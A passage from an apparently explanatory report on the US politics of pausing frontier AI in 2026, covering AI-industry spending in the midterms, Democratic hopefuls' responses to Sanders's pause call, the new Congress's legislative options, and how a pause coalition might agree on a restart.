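The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can make an unknown candidate familiar.

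Even there, Bores lost although Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Leading the Future also lost financial support over the race. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation, and the investor Ron Conway later announced that he would not give again.

The money did not always buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. In South Carolina, two industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. She lost a seat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

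Opponents of regulation can block a federal bill without winning most elections. A bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then avoid a veto, so 41 senators are usually enough to stop it.

### How presidential hopefuls answered Sanders

Soon after OpenAI announced its August halt, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). Only one answered directly, and none embraced the proposal. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

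Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising it. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he said, though he was mostly talking about energy. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data-centre bill and declined to comment on stopping AI itself. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on data centres in three states. These answers fit the polls, in which opposing data centres is safer than opposing frontier training.

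Some politicians became bolder within weeks. On 12 September, after Amodei's essay, Khanna called for a pause on recursive self-improvement and then for a ban, along with criminal penalties for developers whose AI breaks the law (The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026)). Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to withdraw Astra if it could not guarantee the model's safety. Khanna could more easily ask for a ban once a leading chief executive had said AI was advancing too fast, because he no longer had to persuade people that the danger was real.

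Republicans have shifted on data centres as well. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium, but he lost to the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed. The progressive pollster Adam Carlson worries that Vice President JD Vance could support a moratorium before most Democratic candidates do.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Several of their candidates, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio, had campaigned against data centres, and 43 cities voted for restrictions. In an NBC exit poll, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*). This is stronger evidence that AI influences votes than the earlier polls provided, but the question combined AI with data centres. Voters were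 also angry about inflation, energy prices and the war in Iran, so nobody can tell how many seats AI decided.

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump keeps his veto, which only a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override.

| Proposal | What Democratic control adds | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pause and ban | Representatives Casar and Yassamin Ansari want both on the first day | Veto, and caution among other Democrats |
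| Licensing | El-Sayed wants an agency with powers like those of the drug regulator | Veto, and disagreement over who should issue licences |
| Staged release | Committees can demand test results and question executives | Companies still decide who gets access |
| Disclosure and audits | Maria Cantwell, likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants audits before release | 60 votes in the Senate, though some bills have Republican support |
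| Data-centre moratorium | More support for taxing data centres and making them pay for the grid | "An immediate veto", predicts Michael Strobaek of the bank Lombard Odier |

The clearest change is in the chance that Congress will override state AI laws, a step most supporters of a halt oppose. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) describes this as far less likely now, because Democrats generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. The outgoing Republican Congress could still try before January.

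Committees can also investigate without the president's signature. House Democrats had already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, and they will now have the power to issue subpoenas. If they had held that power in September, they could have subpoenaed the records that OpenAI had been slow to provide about the Hugging Face attack. An investigation may produce evidence that persuades some Republicans to support a law, though it can't stop a training run.

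### Could the coalition agree on when to restart?

Suppose Congress imposes a pause, and two years later independent evaluators are confident they can detect dangerous behaviour in new models. Many safety campaigners would accept a cautious restart. Unions might object, because a reliable model can replace more workers than an unreliable one. If Congress instead guaranteed incomes and retraining while the tests remained poor, unions might accept a restart and many safety campaigners would object.

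Safety campaigners would disagree among themselves too. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at the San Francisco protest, and his institute, MIRI, wants a halt that may last for decades. Some of the Anthropic employees the protesters were trying to persuade might be satisfied with much less.

The rule for ending the pause therefore matters as much as the conditions. If five groups each set one condition, and each condition independently has a 50 per cent chance of being met within two years, a pause that ends only when all five are met has a 3 per cent chance of ending by then. If any three are enough, the chance is 50 per cent, but up to two groups will feel that their allies have abandoned them. These numbers are invented, and real conditions would affect each other, but every group that joins with its own demand makes a unanimous restart less likely.

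Opponents may be able to divide the coalition long before that. National Law Review expects children's online safety and chip export controls to have the best chance of becoming law. A child-safety law would satisfy many parents, and a law that made data centres pay for their own power lines would satisfy many people who live near them. Both could be good laws, but neither would slow frontier training. The remaining members, of whom there were about 200 in San Francisco, would mostly be people who fear losing control of AI.
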